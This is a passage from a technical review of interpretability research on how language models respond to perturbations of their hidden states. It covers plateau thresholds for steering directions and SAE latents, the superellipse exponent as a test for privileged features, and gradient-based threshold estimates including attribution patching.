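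Gurnee had controlled for distance, norm and angle, but the random errors were still isotropic. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment and found the same gap with isotropic errors. With errors along covariance-matched or natural mixtures, the KL divergence was generally close to that of the reconstruction. The two were nearly equal at layer 6, while at other layers the reconstruction sometimes did more damage and sometimes less. Most of the gap therefore arose because isotropic errors do unusually little damage. This only partly defends SAEs, because a reconstruction that kept what the network uses should do less damage than a random mixture of the same size, and these reconstructions didn't do so consistently.

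The stricter control also weakened the evidence for individual latents. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed states along latents that were inactive in the given text. All of these latents changed the output more than isotropic directions did, but only some changed it more than the covariance-matched mixture did. Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had stronger effects. In the forum version of the study, Daniel Lee (2024) points out that these latents may be more aligned with the directions in which natural states vary most.

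The latents of end-to-end SAEs were no more influential than those of ordinary SAEs, even though end-to-end training penalises changes to the network's output. The latents of one end-to-end variant had the weakest effects of all. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these latents are more isotropic.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* moved natural states towards four kinds of target, two of them synthetic combinations of latents, and recorded the distance at which the last layer's response rose most steeply. This distance averaged 20.6 for natural targets and 26.2 for covariance-matched random ones. The first kind of synthetic target replaced each active latent of a natural state with another that is active about as often, at the same strength, and the distance was 24.8. The second kind also matched the angle between each latent and the strongest one, and the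 distance fell to 21.7, close to the natural value.

A natural state is therefore more than an arbitrary set of latents, because the angles between them matter too. But this comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because the second kind of target lay closer to the starting state. The gap between the two kinds of target shrank when the experimenters measured each step relative to the distance to the target.

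### Contrastive directions and the edge of the plateau

Ferreira da Silva later ran the same threshold sweep on contrastive directions, SAE latents and random directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. The concepts were English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female. Each contrastive direction came from thirty pairs of matched prompts.

The sweep then took ten held-out prompts from one class, such as English sentences, and rotated the last token's state towards the other class at constant norm. It applied the rotation at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers with available SAEs. The response was again the Euclidean distance at the second-to-last layer.

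For the SAE comparison, Ferreira da Silva took ten of the most active latents on each held-out prompt. The random directions were differences between the states of randomly chosen web texts, which is a much harder control than isotropic noise.

Perturbations along contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than perturbations along random directions. SAE latents mostly behaved like random directions. Choosing the latents at random, or choosing ones that respond to the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents on English prompts, made little difference. The ordering also held with straight steps instead of rotations, and with KL divergence or cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance. At layer 8 of Gemma the plateaus were weaker, but contrastive directions still differed noticeably from the others.

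In Qwen, the internal response also matched visible behaviour. Ferreira da Silva reports that the share of Mandarin in the output peaked at about 80% of tokens with a rotation of about 20 degrees, which moves a state by 0.35 times its length. The internal response peaked at roughly the same angle. The output also began to change at about the angle where the internal response began to rise. An experimenter could therefore have used the internal curve to choose a steering strength for this concept, but only after running the sweep. Ferreira da Silva adds that how well steering works depends on the input and the concept.

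These results cover only three concepts, mostly in early layers. The published curves show all three for Gemma but only English to Mandarin for the other two models. Language may also be an unusually easy case, because it affects nearly every token that follows. Random differences between mostly English web texts contain little of the contrast between English and Mandarin, so a control that matches their covariance doesn't make a comparable change.

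The starting states may also have favored the contrastive directions. The English-to-Mandarin direction is the Mandarin mean minus the English mean, and the sweep started from English prompts, so some of the response could come from removing what marks the text as English. This would be a milder form of the problem Lee and Heimersheim found. The random directions had no such relation to the prompt, and rotation removes only the part of a direction that lies along the state itself.

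Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's later study avoids this by starting from 30 unrelated web texts. In Gemma, they rotated these states towards a wealth direction and a gender direction. At every angle, each direction produced a stronger response than isotropic directions for at least 63% of the texts, which is a modest majority given how easy isotropic controls are to beat. Their separate test, which compares directions with mixtures of them, does distinguish SAE latents from random directions, so the sweep result is not conclusive about SAEs.

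A threshold sweep can't validate MELBO directions in the same way. MELBO selects vectors for producing a large response, so they will produce a larger response than random vectors whenever the optimisation works. DAS has the same circularity. Evidence for MELBO has to come from something it doesn't optimise, such as coherent behaviour on new prompts. Mack did find that random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the model's answer or left it unchanged. But those vectors weren't optimised, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the network's own features from directions that merely exploit its weaknesses.

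### Controls for a claim about one behaviour

A low threshold shows that the output is sensitive to a direction. Steering studies usually claim more, namely that the direction moves one particular behaviour. For that claim, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, argue that equal length doesn't make two perturbations equally strong. For a small step of length c along a unit vector v, the KL divergence is approximately

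$$\kappa \approx \tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v,$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the output probabilities change in each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is 4 for the candidate and 1 for the control, the candidate causes four times the divergence at the same length, and the control needs twice the length to match it. Luo and colleagues therefore scale every direction to cause the same divergence on neutral prompts, then compare the effects on the target behaviour. This would be the wrong control for a claim about thresholds, since it removes the difference in sensitivity that such a claim is about.

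At layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, a contrastive direction against sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong) raised the logit difference between the two possible answers by an average of 4.23. The controls were 320 directions from each of three families: isotropic random directions, random directions within the eight dimensions in which states varied most, and directions made by randomly flipping the sign of each prompt pair's difference before averaging.

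| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Spread (standard deviation) of cosines with the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The candidate's average effect passed the preregistered test against the first two families but failed against the third, with a corrected p-value of 0.016 where the test required less than 0.01. The effect also varied widely between items, and on at least seven of the 128 the logit difference fell by 1.5 or more.

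The random-sign control is hard to beat partly because it often contains the candidate. If the individual differences $d_i$ mostly lie along one line, any signed sum of them lies near that line too. Let u be the unit vector along their mean. The spread of the cosines is then approximately

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The formula gives 0.61 here, close to the measured 0.58, and adding more pairs doesn't automatically reduce it. All four draws that beat the candidate had cosines of at least 0.80 with it. Random-difference controls should be less prone to this, because their pairs come from unrelated texts.

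Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the candidate had 73% of its effect on average, so a candidate that beats isotropic noise may still be only roughly the right direction. Reversing the candidate produced an effect of −3.90, which rules out a general disturbance as the explanation. These results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports more favourable results for contrastive directions. Raj tested seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fixing the layer and strength before the final evaluation. Contrastive directions did substantially better than norm-matched random directions, directions from shuffled labels, and directions matched by KL divergence. This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' results, since 316 of their 320 random-sign directions also fell short of the candidate. They applied a stricter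 test of whether the remaining overlap was small enough to rule out chance.

Luo and colleagues also had more success with language than with subtler concepts. A direction for continuing English text in French passed their full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passes were sensitive to a small departure from the test's assumption that the signs are random. Ferreira da Silva's clearest results also involve a change of language, so they may overstate how early other concepts leave the plateau.

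Even a direction that beats every control may have the wrong label. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They applied the anti-sycophancy directions in Qwen and DeepSeek and scored each model in two ways. All four scores rose when the user was wrong, but three of them fell when the user was right, as they would if the direction made the model disagree regardless of whether the user was right.

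## Comparing single directions with mixtures of them

Researchers can compare two candidate directions with mixtures of the two, which lie in the same plane. This tests the error-correction account of plateaus more directly than comparing a candidate with a random control, because a network that filters out interference should respond more readily to a single feature than to a blend of several.

### Why overlapping directions need error correction

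Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how many new features a network can compute from inputs that overlap. Their main example is a network that computes the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) does this for one pair, so the obvious design uses one neuron for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If only a few features are active at a time, far fewer neurons are enough. Each neuron checks whether at least two features in a random subset are active, and averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both x₁ and x₂ gives their AND with a small error. Even an MLP with random weights represents these ANDs linearly, so a probe can find features that later layers never use.

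Interference from active features can cause false readings on inactive ones. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that if k features with random directions are active in d dimensions, these false readings have a standard deviation of about √(k/d). With 40 active features and 4,000 dimensions, this is 0.1, compared with a reading of 1 for an active feature. An error of that size matters little for a single reading, but the largest false reading among a million inactive features would be about 0.5, which is hard to tell from a real one.

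Errors can also grow exponentially with depth if each layer computes directly from the previous layer's noisy output. Hänni and colleagues therefore put error-correction layers between the computing layers. In an error-correction layer, each active feature adds +1 or −1 to the inputs of its own random set of neurons, and each neuron applies a staircase function that is flat around whole numbers. Between 0 and 1, the staircase is

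$$\mathrm{round}(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23).$$

A neuron whose input should be 0 outputs exactly 0 as long as the interference stays below 1/3. With these layers, a network of width d can run deep logical circuits that have roughly d^1.5 features per layer.

When two features of such a layer are inactive, a step of length t along one of them changes the inputs of its neurons by t, so the output starts to change at t = 1/3. If the two features share no neurons, a step of the same length along an equal mixture of them changes each input by only t/√2, so the output stays the same until t ≈ 0.47, which is 41% further.

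This construction shows that a network could work this way, but not that trained networks do. It assumes that features are binary and sparse, and Hänni and colleagues consider the plateaus in GPT-2 only weak evidence of error correction. Whether even a small trained network computes in superposition seems to depend on the training objective. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over a network with 50 neurons trained to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the usual version, trained on squared error, mostly exploits a term that mixes the inputs. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) instead uses the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. The resulting network seems to compute in superposition, giving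 each input a code across the neurons. Hand-designed binary codes come within 10 to 20% of its loss.

### The plateau-breaking angle and the exponent p

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the prediction in large language models. Their threshold is the *plateau-breaking angle*, the smallest rotation of the hidden state that moves the later response past the cut-off they set for each pair of directions.

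For each pair, they first remove the part of each direction that lies along the state h, then make the two directions perpendicular to each other. This gives unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, which they combine using a mixing angle φ:

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; d_1 + \sin\varphi\; d_2 .$$

An angle of 0 gives $d_1$, 90 degrees gives $d_2$, and 45 degrees gives an equal mixture. Every mixture has length 1. Rotating h by an angle α towards d(φ) changes it by

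$$v = \sin\alpha\,\|h\|\,d(\varphi) - (1-\cos\alpha)\,h .$$

Their model assumes that the network has a set of privileged directions $f_i$, and that the response R depends on how far v goes along each one:

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the sensitivity to direction i, F is some function of the total, and all directions share the exponent p. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two of the privileged directions and the others contribute very little. The sum then has two terms. The part of v along h drops out because it is perpendicular to both directions. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a fixed level ξ:

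$$\sin^p\!\alpha\;\|h\|^p\,\big(w_1\cos^p\varphi + w_2\sin^p\varphi\big) = \xi .$$

Sweeps along $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone give two plateau-breaking angles, α₁ and α₂. The first sweep shows that $w_1\|h\|^p = \xi/\sin^p\alpha_1$, and the second gives $w_2$ in the same way. Substituting both removes the unknown level and the length of the state:

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

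Each bracket is the distance moved along one direction, divided by the distance that breaks the plateau when moving along that direction alone. If we plot one bracket against the other, the points where the plateau breaks form a curve called a superellipse. The curve is a straight line for p = 1 and a quarter circle for p = 2, and it approaches the corner of a square as p grows. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure about 33 points per pair and choose the p that fits them best.

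In the square limit, the plateau breaks only when one of the fractions reaches 1, so the two directions have independent thresholds, like two features with separate neurons in the staircase layer. At p = 2, whether the plateau breaks depends only on the length of the rescaled step.

### Why p = 2 privileges no direction

With p = 2, the sum becomes $v^\top A v$, where $A = \sum_i w_i f_i f_i^\top$. This matrix has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the state has dimensions, so it can't make more features stand out than the state has dimensions, which superposition would require.

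Even two perpendicular features don't stand out from their mixtures. If both have weight 1, the sum for a unit step at angle φ from the first feature is cos²φ + sin²φ, which is always 1, so any other perpendicular pair in the plane would give the same sum. If the weights are 4 and 1, the sum is 4 along the first feature, 1 along the second and 2.5 along an equal mixture, so the mixture has a stronger effect than the second feature.

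When p is above 2, even a weak feature is a local peak in sensitivity. Turning from the weaker feature towards the stronger one by a small angle ε lowers the weaker feature's term by about $w_2\,p\,\varepsilon^2/2$ and raises the stronger feature's term by about $w_1\varepsilon^p$. For a small enough angle the loss is larger, because $\varepsilon^p$ shrinks faster than $\varepsilon^2$. A mixture further away can still be more sensitive than the weaker feature. With weights of 4 and 1 and p = 4, an equal mixture gives 1.25, while the weaker feature gives 1.

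### Results in six language models

The main experiment used 33 contrastive directions in Gemma-2-9B. Fourteen came from two-way contrasts such as gender, wealth and verb tense, ten from natural languages and nine from programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 with a cosine below 0.1, because making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them. They also checked that mixtures produce sensible combinations of concepts. The model continued "The other day I met someone who" by describing a penniless man when steered towards poverty, and a homeless woman when steered towards a mixture of poverty and female gender.

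The table compares the contrastive directions with the other types. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the perpendicular directions along which states vary most.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p | Extra distance for an equal mixture, at the mean p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
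| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The last column follows from the superellipse equation. Suppose both directions have the same threshold angle α₁. At φ = 45 degrees, the two fractions are equal, so each must be $2^{-1/p}$ for their pth powers to add up to 1. This gives

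$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = \sqrt2\cdot 2^{-1/p} = 2^{\,1/2-1/p}.$$

The ratio is 1 at p = 2, rises to 1.06 at p = 2.42, and approaches 1.41 as p grows. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, an equal mixture would break it at 21.3 degrees with p = 2.42 and at 28.9 degrees with fully independent thresholds. So Gemma responds differently to these directions than to their mixtures, but its response is much closer to the p = 2 case than to the staircase layer.

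Because the effect is small, an experimenter who has measured the thresholds of two directions can use the formula with p = 2 to estimate the threshold of any mixture of them. For a typical contrastive pair, the estimate should be accurate to within about 6%. The formula can't predict the thresholds of the two directions themselves.

The exponent of any single pair is weak evidence, because at p = 2.30 the curve lies only about 2.5% outside the p = 2 ellipse on average, and the typical error of a fit is up to 2%. The argument therefore relies on averages across pairs. The pairs aren't independent, since each contrastive direction appears in about 19 of them, but the confidence intervals account for this by resampling directions instead of pairs.

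Random differences, the strictest control, have a mean exponent close to 2, so the contrastive result doesn't come from averaging differences or from the way natural states vary. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, since its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals. MELBO also searches for peaks in the response, so mixtures of its directions would tend to have less effect even if the peaks had nothing to do with features.

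The contrastive result held in five more models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also varied the layers, token position, source of the texts, cut-off and measure of the response, and replaced rotations with straight steps. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. They tested SAE latents only in Gemma.

In a further test, they gradually tilted the directions in 40 contrastive pairs towards random ones. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0, as it should if it depends on how well the directions line up with something the network treats specially.

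### A toy network with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small network whose true features are known, using a design from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). The network receives a long list of numbers, two of them 1 and the rest 0, with random noise added to each. It has to output the list without the noise. The hidden layer has fewer neurons than the list has entries, so the features must share neurons. Each neuron applies tanh³, which is nearly flat around zero and levels off at ±1, so it suppresses small signals much as the staircase does.

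Vaintrob trained such networks and found that the weights into the hidden layer clustered around zero and two values of opposite sign. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim skipped this training and drew each weight at random from −1, 0 and 1, tuning only the proportion of zeros and the overall scales of the input and output. Their experiment therefore tests whether the method detects error correction that is known to be there, not whether training produces it.

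With 1,024 neurons and four to sixteen times as many features, the exponent for true feature directions was between 3 and 3.4. In the version with 8,192 features, a step along a single feature broke the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3, and a step along an equal mixture of two features broke it at 4.70. The step along the mixture had to be about 12% longer, which is what the formula gives for p = 3.

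The formula is much less accurate for blends of many features. For n equally sensitive directions blended in equal amounts, the response model predicts a threshold $n^{1/2-1/p}$ times that of a single direction. A random direction blends all 8,192 features in varying amounts, and with p = 3 its threshold should be more than three times that of a single feature. The measured threshold was 5.93, only 1.4 times that of a single feature. The exponent from pairs therefore greatly overstates how well this network resists broad blends, which matters because interference in a real network comes from many features at once.

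When the candidate directions in the toy network were slightly wrong, with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features, the exponent dropped from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that the 2.3 they typically find in language models is probably a lower bound, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They put little weight on the toy network's exact values, since it has only two layers, binary features and an unusual activation function. Their inference is plausible, but a network with a true exponent of 2.3 would give the same result even if the directions were perfectly aligned.

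### Why SAE latents can look random and still have p above 2

In Ferreira da Silva's earlier threshold sweep, SAE latents mostly behaved like random directions. Lee and Heimersheim likewise found that only some latents had more effect than their covariance-matched control. These results are compatible with an exponent of p = 2.28, because p compares a mixture with the two directions in it after dividing by each direction's own threshold.

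Suppose two SAE latents and two random directions all break the plateau at 30 degrees. A sweep along each one would find no difference between the latents and the random directions. But an equal mixture of the two latents would break the plateau at 31.4 degrees (exponent p = 2.28), and an equal mixture of the two random directions would break it at 30.3 degrees (p = 2.05). The sweep also used a different sample of latents, those active on each prompt, whereas the exponent test used the 33 most active latents across 10,000 web texts.

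The exponent also reveals only a limited amount about raw sensitivity, because each direction is divided by its own threshold. At p = 2.42, if one direction needs a step more than 12% longer than the other, an equal mixture of the two breaks the plateau at a shorter step than the less sensitive direction does. Thresholds often differ by more than that, so some mixtures will have more effect than some real features. Someone choosing which direction to steer along still needs the raw thresholds.

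### Limits of the exponent

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for the directions with the highest exponent p, but the search turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

A high exponent also doesn't show that the model computes in superposition. Gemma-2-9B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so 33 concepts could each have a separate direction and threshold without any overlap. A staircase layer with one neuron per feature would also give a high p. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that being able to decode a function from a network's states doesn't show that training found the mechanism of a formal construction.

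If the model does have thousands of overlapping features, those outside the pair may contribute more than the derivation assumes. Each contributes little because it is nearly perpendicular to both directions, but these contributions add up. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between a step and an unrelated feature is typically about 0.017, so each feature adds roughly 0.0001 to the sum at p = 2.3. If 16,000 such features had the same weight as the tested direction, they would together add about 1.5, compared with 1 from the direction itself. This shared background would make pure directions and mixtures look more alike, so the fitted p would understate the exponent in the response model.

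Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that error correction may not use fixed directions, and that later layers could instead return displaced states to a curved surface of natural states. Finlayson and colleagues, who cite their result, describe error correction in terms of regions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they often found two low-sensitivity regions along a refusal direction, one containing states from refusals and the other containing states from compliant answers. Moving the state of only the first reply token into the refusal region made the model refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?" In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek also had separate regions, and the English region was the largest.

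On this view, the threshold along a direction is the distance to the edge of the current region, and p describes the shape of that edge between two directions. A region with flat edges facing both directions would give a high p even if those directions had no special role in other regions. The response model also treats steps along d and −d as equivalent, although the next region may be much closer on one side. The fits use only mixtures with positive amounts of both directions. Still, the exponent stayed above 2 when the starting states came from Chinese Wikipedia or computer code, which suggests that the same directions matter in more than one part of the space. But each fit uses the median response over 30 texts, so it can't show whether a direction is privileged at every state or only at most of them.

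## Calculating the threshold from gradients and margins

The thresholds so far came from sweeps, which run the perturbed network many times. The simplest way to calculate a threshold uses only the margin and its gradient, both from the unperturbed run.

### The first-order threshold

Let m be the margin at state h and g its gradient with respect to h. After a step of size t along a unit vector v, the first-order prediction of the margin is m + t g·v. The rival overtakes the chosen answer when this reaches zero, so the predicted threshold is

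$$t^* = \frac{m}{-g\cdot v},$$

provided that g·v is negative. Otherwise the formula predicts that the answer never flips. With a margin of 2 that falls by 0.5 per unit step, the flip should come at a step of 4. If there are several rivals, each has its own margin and gradient, and the smallest t* counts. The margin falls fastest along −g, where t* equals m/‖g‖. This is the first-order radius, and in a linear network no shorter step in any direction could flip the answer.

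On a plateau, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose the margin after a step of size a is

$$m(a) = -3\tanh\!\left(\frac{a-5}{3}\right).$$

The margin starts at 2.79, falls slowly at first, crosses zero at a = 5 and levels off near −3. The initial slope is only −0.133, so the formula predicts a flip at 2.79/0.133, or about 21, but the true threshold is 5. The table gives the prediction from other starting points on the same curve.

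| True distance to the flip | Margin | Slope | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | −0.90 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.28 | −0.42 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 2.79 | −0.13 | 21 |
| 8 | 2.97 | −0.02 | 155 |

The predictions are up to 19 times too large, but they are in the right order. The order can be wrong when states have differently shaped responses. For example, a second state whose margin is 2 − 0.25a flips at a = 8, exactly as the formula predicts. The plateau state flips earlier, at 5, but the formula predicts 21 and so ranks it as more robust. Ranking by the margin alone makes the same mistake, since the margin is 2.79 for the plateau state and 2 for the second state.

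### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching, relies on the same extrapolation. If M is the output measure and patching would change a component's activation from a to a′, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot(a'-a).$$

The threshold formula solves for the step that produces a given change in output. Attribution patching uses the same assumption, that the slope stays constant along the step, to estimate the change in output from a given step. Attribution patching is fast because two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. For a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, each of which needs a separate run under exact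 patching.

Kramár and colleagues found that the method misses important components in two situations. One is saturated attention. When only one token's attention score varies, its attention weight is a sigmoid of that score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the sigmoid's slope is 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it falls by 0.88. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

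The gradient estimate can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects partly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 20 times too small. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates makes such errors less likely.

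Correcting the nonlinearity nearest to the component isn't enough in general. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). They add the second-order term

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,\qquad \delta = a'-a,$$

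where H is the Hessian of M at the unpatched activation. One extra backward pass gives Hδ without computing the whole matrix. In the plateau example, the second-order term brings the predicted threshold down from 21 to 6.8. A multi-step version splits the patch into several pieces and recomputes both terms for each.

The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

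| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

In Pythia-410M on the IOI task, the patch is so large that a single second-order step overshoots and more than doubles the error. The same happens on the plateau curve at a step of 20, where the margin falls by 5.8, compared with a first-order estimate of 2.7 and a second-order estimate of 19.2.

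The factual-recall errors are harder to explain. For a smooth network, averaging the gradient over the whole path would give the exact effect, but averaging ten samples along the path still left an error of 63.9% in Pythia-410M. Either the response changes too sharply for ten samples to be enough, or the calculation has some other source of error.

A later method corrects the estimates with a few exact measurements instead of a higher derivative. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on one prompt have the same sign, and that each component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. In Gemma-2-9B, they patched 256 neurons per layer exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error of a representative subset. This lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the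 same amount of computation on exact patches alone. For average effects on factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75 to 79% of the error. Part of the error is therefore systematic, and an experimenter can correct it, but only by running some of the interventions.

### Predicting which rewritten questions fail

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold formula on perturbations caused by changes to the prompt. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, each with six rewrites, such as one that adds irrelevant information. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly and got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions wrong.

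Let δ be the difference between the rewritten and original prompts' hidden states at the last token, halfway through the network. For each wrong option j, with margin $m_j$ and gradient $g_j$, the first-order score is

$$R = \max_j \frac{-\,g_j\cdot\delta}{m_j}.$$

R is the length of δ divided by the predicted threshold in that direction, so the answer should flip when R exceeds 1. R almost never exceeded 1, even among the 193 failures. As a ranking, R had an AUROC of 0.683, well below the 0.869 of the original margin alone. Dividing by the margin should preserve the margin's information, so the numerator must have made the ranking worse overall.

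Measuring how the network changed the displacement worked better. When Hu and colleagues combined the margin with the length of δ and the factor by which it grew from the middle layer to the end, the AUROC rose to 0.907. Their best compact model reached 0.953 in Qwen3-32B, using the margin, the length of the displacement after layer 52 of 64, and its growth over the next two layers. In Gemma 4 31B, a version that uses layers 38 to 45 of 60 reached 0.910, compared with 0.787 for the margin alone. These scores are for questions and types of rewrite not used for fitting, but Hu and colleagues chose the layers after looking at results on the same benchmark.

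In pairs of rewrites of the same question where one failed and one succeeded, the failed rewrite had the larger growth factor 77.8% of the time. The original margin was the same for both, so the growth factor doesn't just measure how hard the question is.

The compact model is less useful for calculating thresholds because it needs the rewritten prompt's hidden states at layer 54, by which point the network has done most of the computation for its answer. It also transferred imperfectly to ReClor, a benchmark of logical reasoning questions. Its AUROC for Qwen there was 0.926, below the 0.956 of the margin alone, and it predicted an average failure rate of 10.0% when 2.5% of the rewrites failed.

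It also leaves out the direction of the displacement. If $\delta_a$ is the displacement at the start of the two-layer window and $\delta_b$ the displacement at the end, we can always write

$$\delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + \rho\,\|\delta_a\|\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\delta_a$. The growth factor is $\sqrt{(1+q)^2+\rho^2}$, which doesn't depend on $\hat r$. For example, if $\delta_a$ is (1, 0), the endpoints (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same growth. But if the margin's gradient is (0.2, −1), the first endpoint lowers the margin by 0.8 and the second raises it by 1.2.

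To test whether the direction of a displacement matters in Qwen, Hu and colleagues took a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question and gave each the other's $\hat r$, keeping q, ρ and the length of the displacement fixed. They could make both swaps for 44 questions. Swapping corrected 33 of the 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random rotations through the same angle. It made 34.1% of the successful rewrites fail, compared with about 1.1% for the random rotations. The effect of a displacement on the answer therefore depends on its direction as well as its length and growth.

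Hu and colleagues say that the poor result for R rules out only one approximation, which uses a single token position and a layer in the middle of the network, not gradient calculations in general. A rewrite also changes the states at other positions, and later attention blocks bring those changes to the last token. R would omit these changes even if every layer were linear.

### Margin and distance

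The margin depends on the scale of the logits, so it can't measure distance by itself. Doubling all the logits doubles the margin, but every answer still flips at the same step size. Dividing the margin by the gradient removes this dependence, because the gradient doubles too. This is the argument for the first-order radius, and it works in some settings.

Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, tested this calculation in ELF, a model that turns noise into a sequence of vectors over many steps and converts the vectors into tokens at the end. They perturbed the vectors and checked whether any token changed. For perturbations along gradients chosen to favour the strongest rival token, a score based on the radius predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.806 to 1.000 in the nine conditions where they could calculate it. The margin alone had an AUROC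 of 0.423 to 0.859.

Most of this advantage came from the perturbation's size, which the radius score includes and the margin doesn't. When Du and Ma divided the size by the margin to make the comparison fair, the radius score was still ahead in all nine conditions, but only by 0.004 to 0.075, and four of the intervals included zero. It had no consistent advantage along random directions. The gradient directions also favour the score, because both come from the same derivative.

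Of 198 gradient perturbations shorter than the predicted radius, 27 still changed a token, so the radius didn't guarantee safety. A guarantee requires a limit on the slope throughout the region, not just the slope at the starting state. If the margin never falls faster than L per unit step, the answer cannot change before m/L. In the plateau example the steepest slope is 1, which gives a lower limit of 2.79, well below the true threshold of 5. In a large network, finding a useful L is much harder than computing one gradient.

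At the last hidden state, the problem disappears because the logits are linear. If token k is the chosen answer and $w_j$ is the unembedding vector of token j, the shortest step that changes the top token has length

$$\min_{j\ne k}\ \frac{m_j}{\|w_k-w_j\|}.$$

This is exact for the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, after the final normalisation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a different bound at the same place, which limits the change in the whole vector of probabilities o. For a tolerance ε, their first-order estimate of the largest allowed perturbation is

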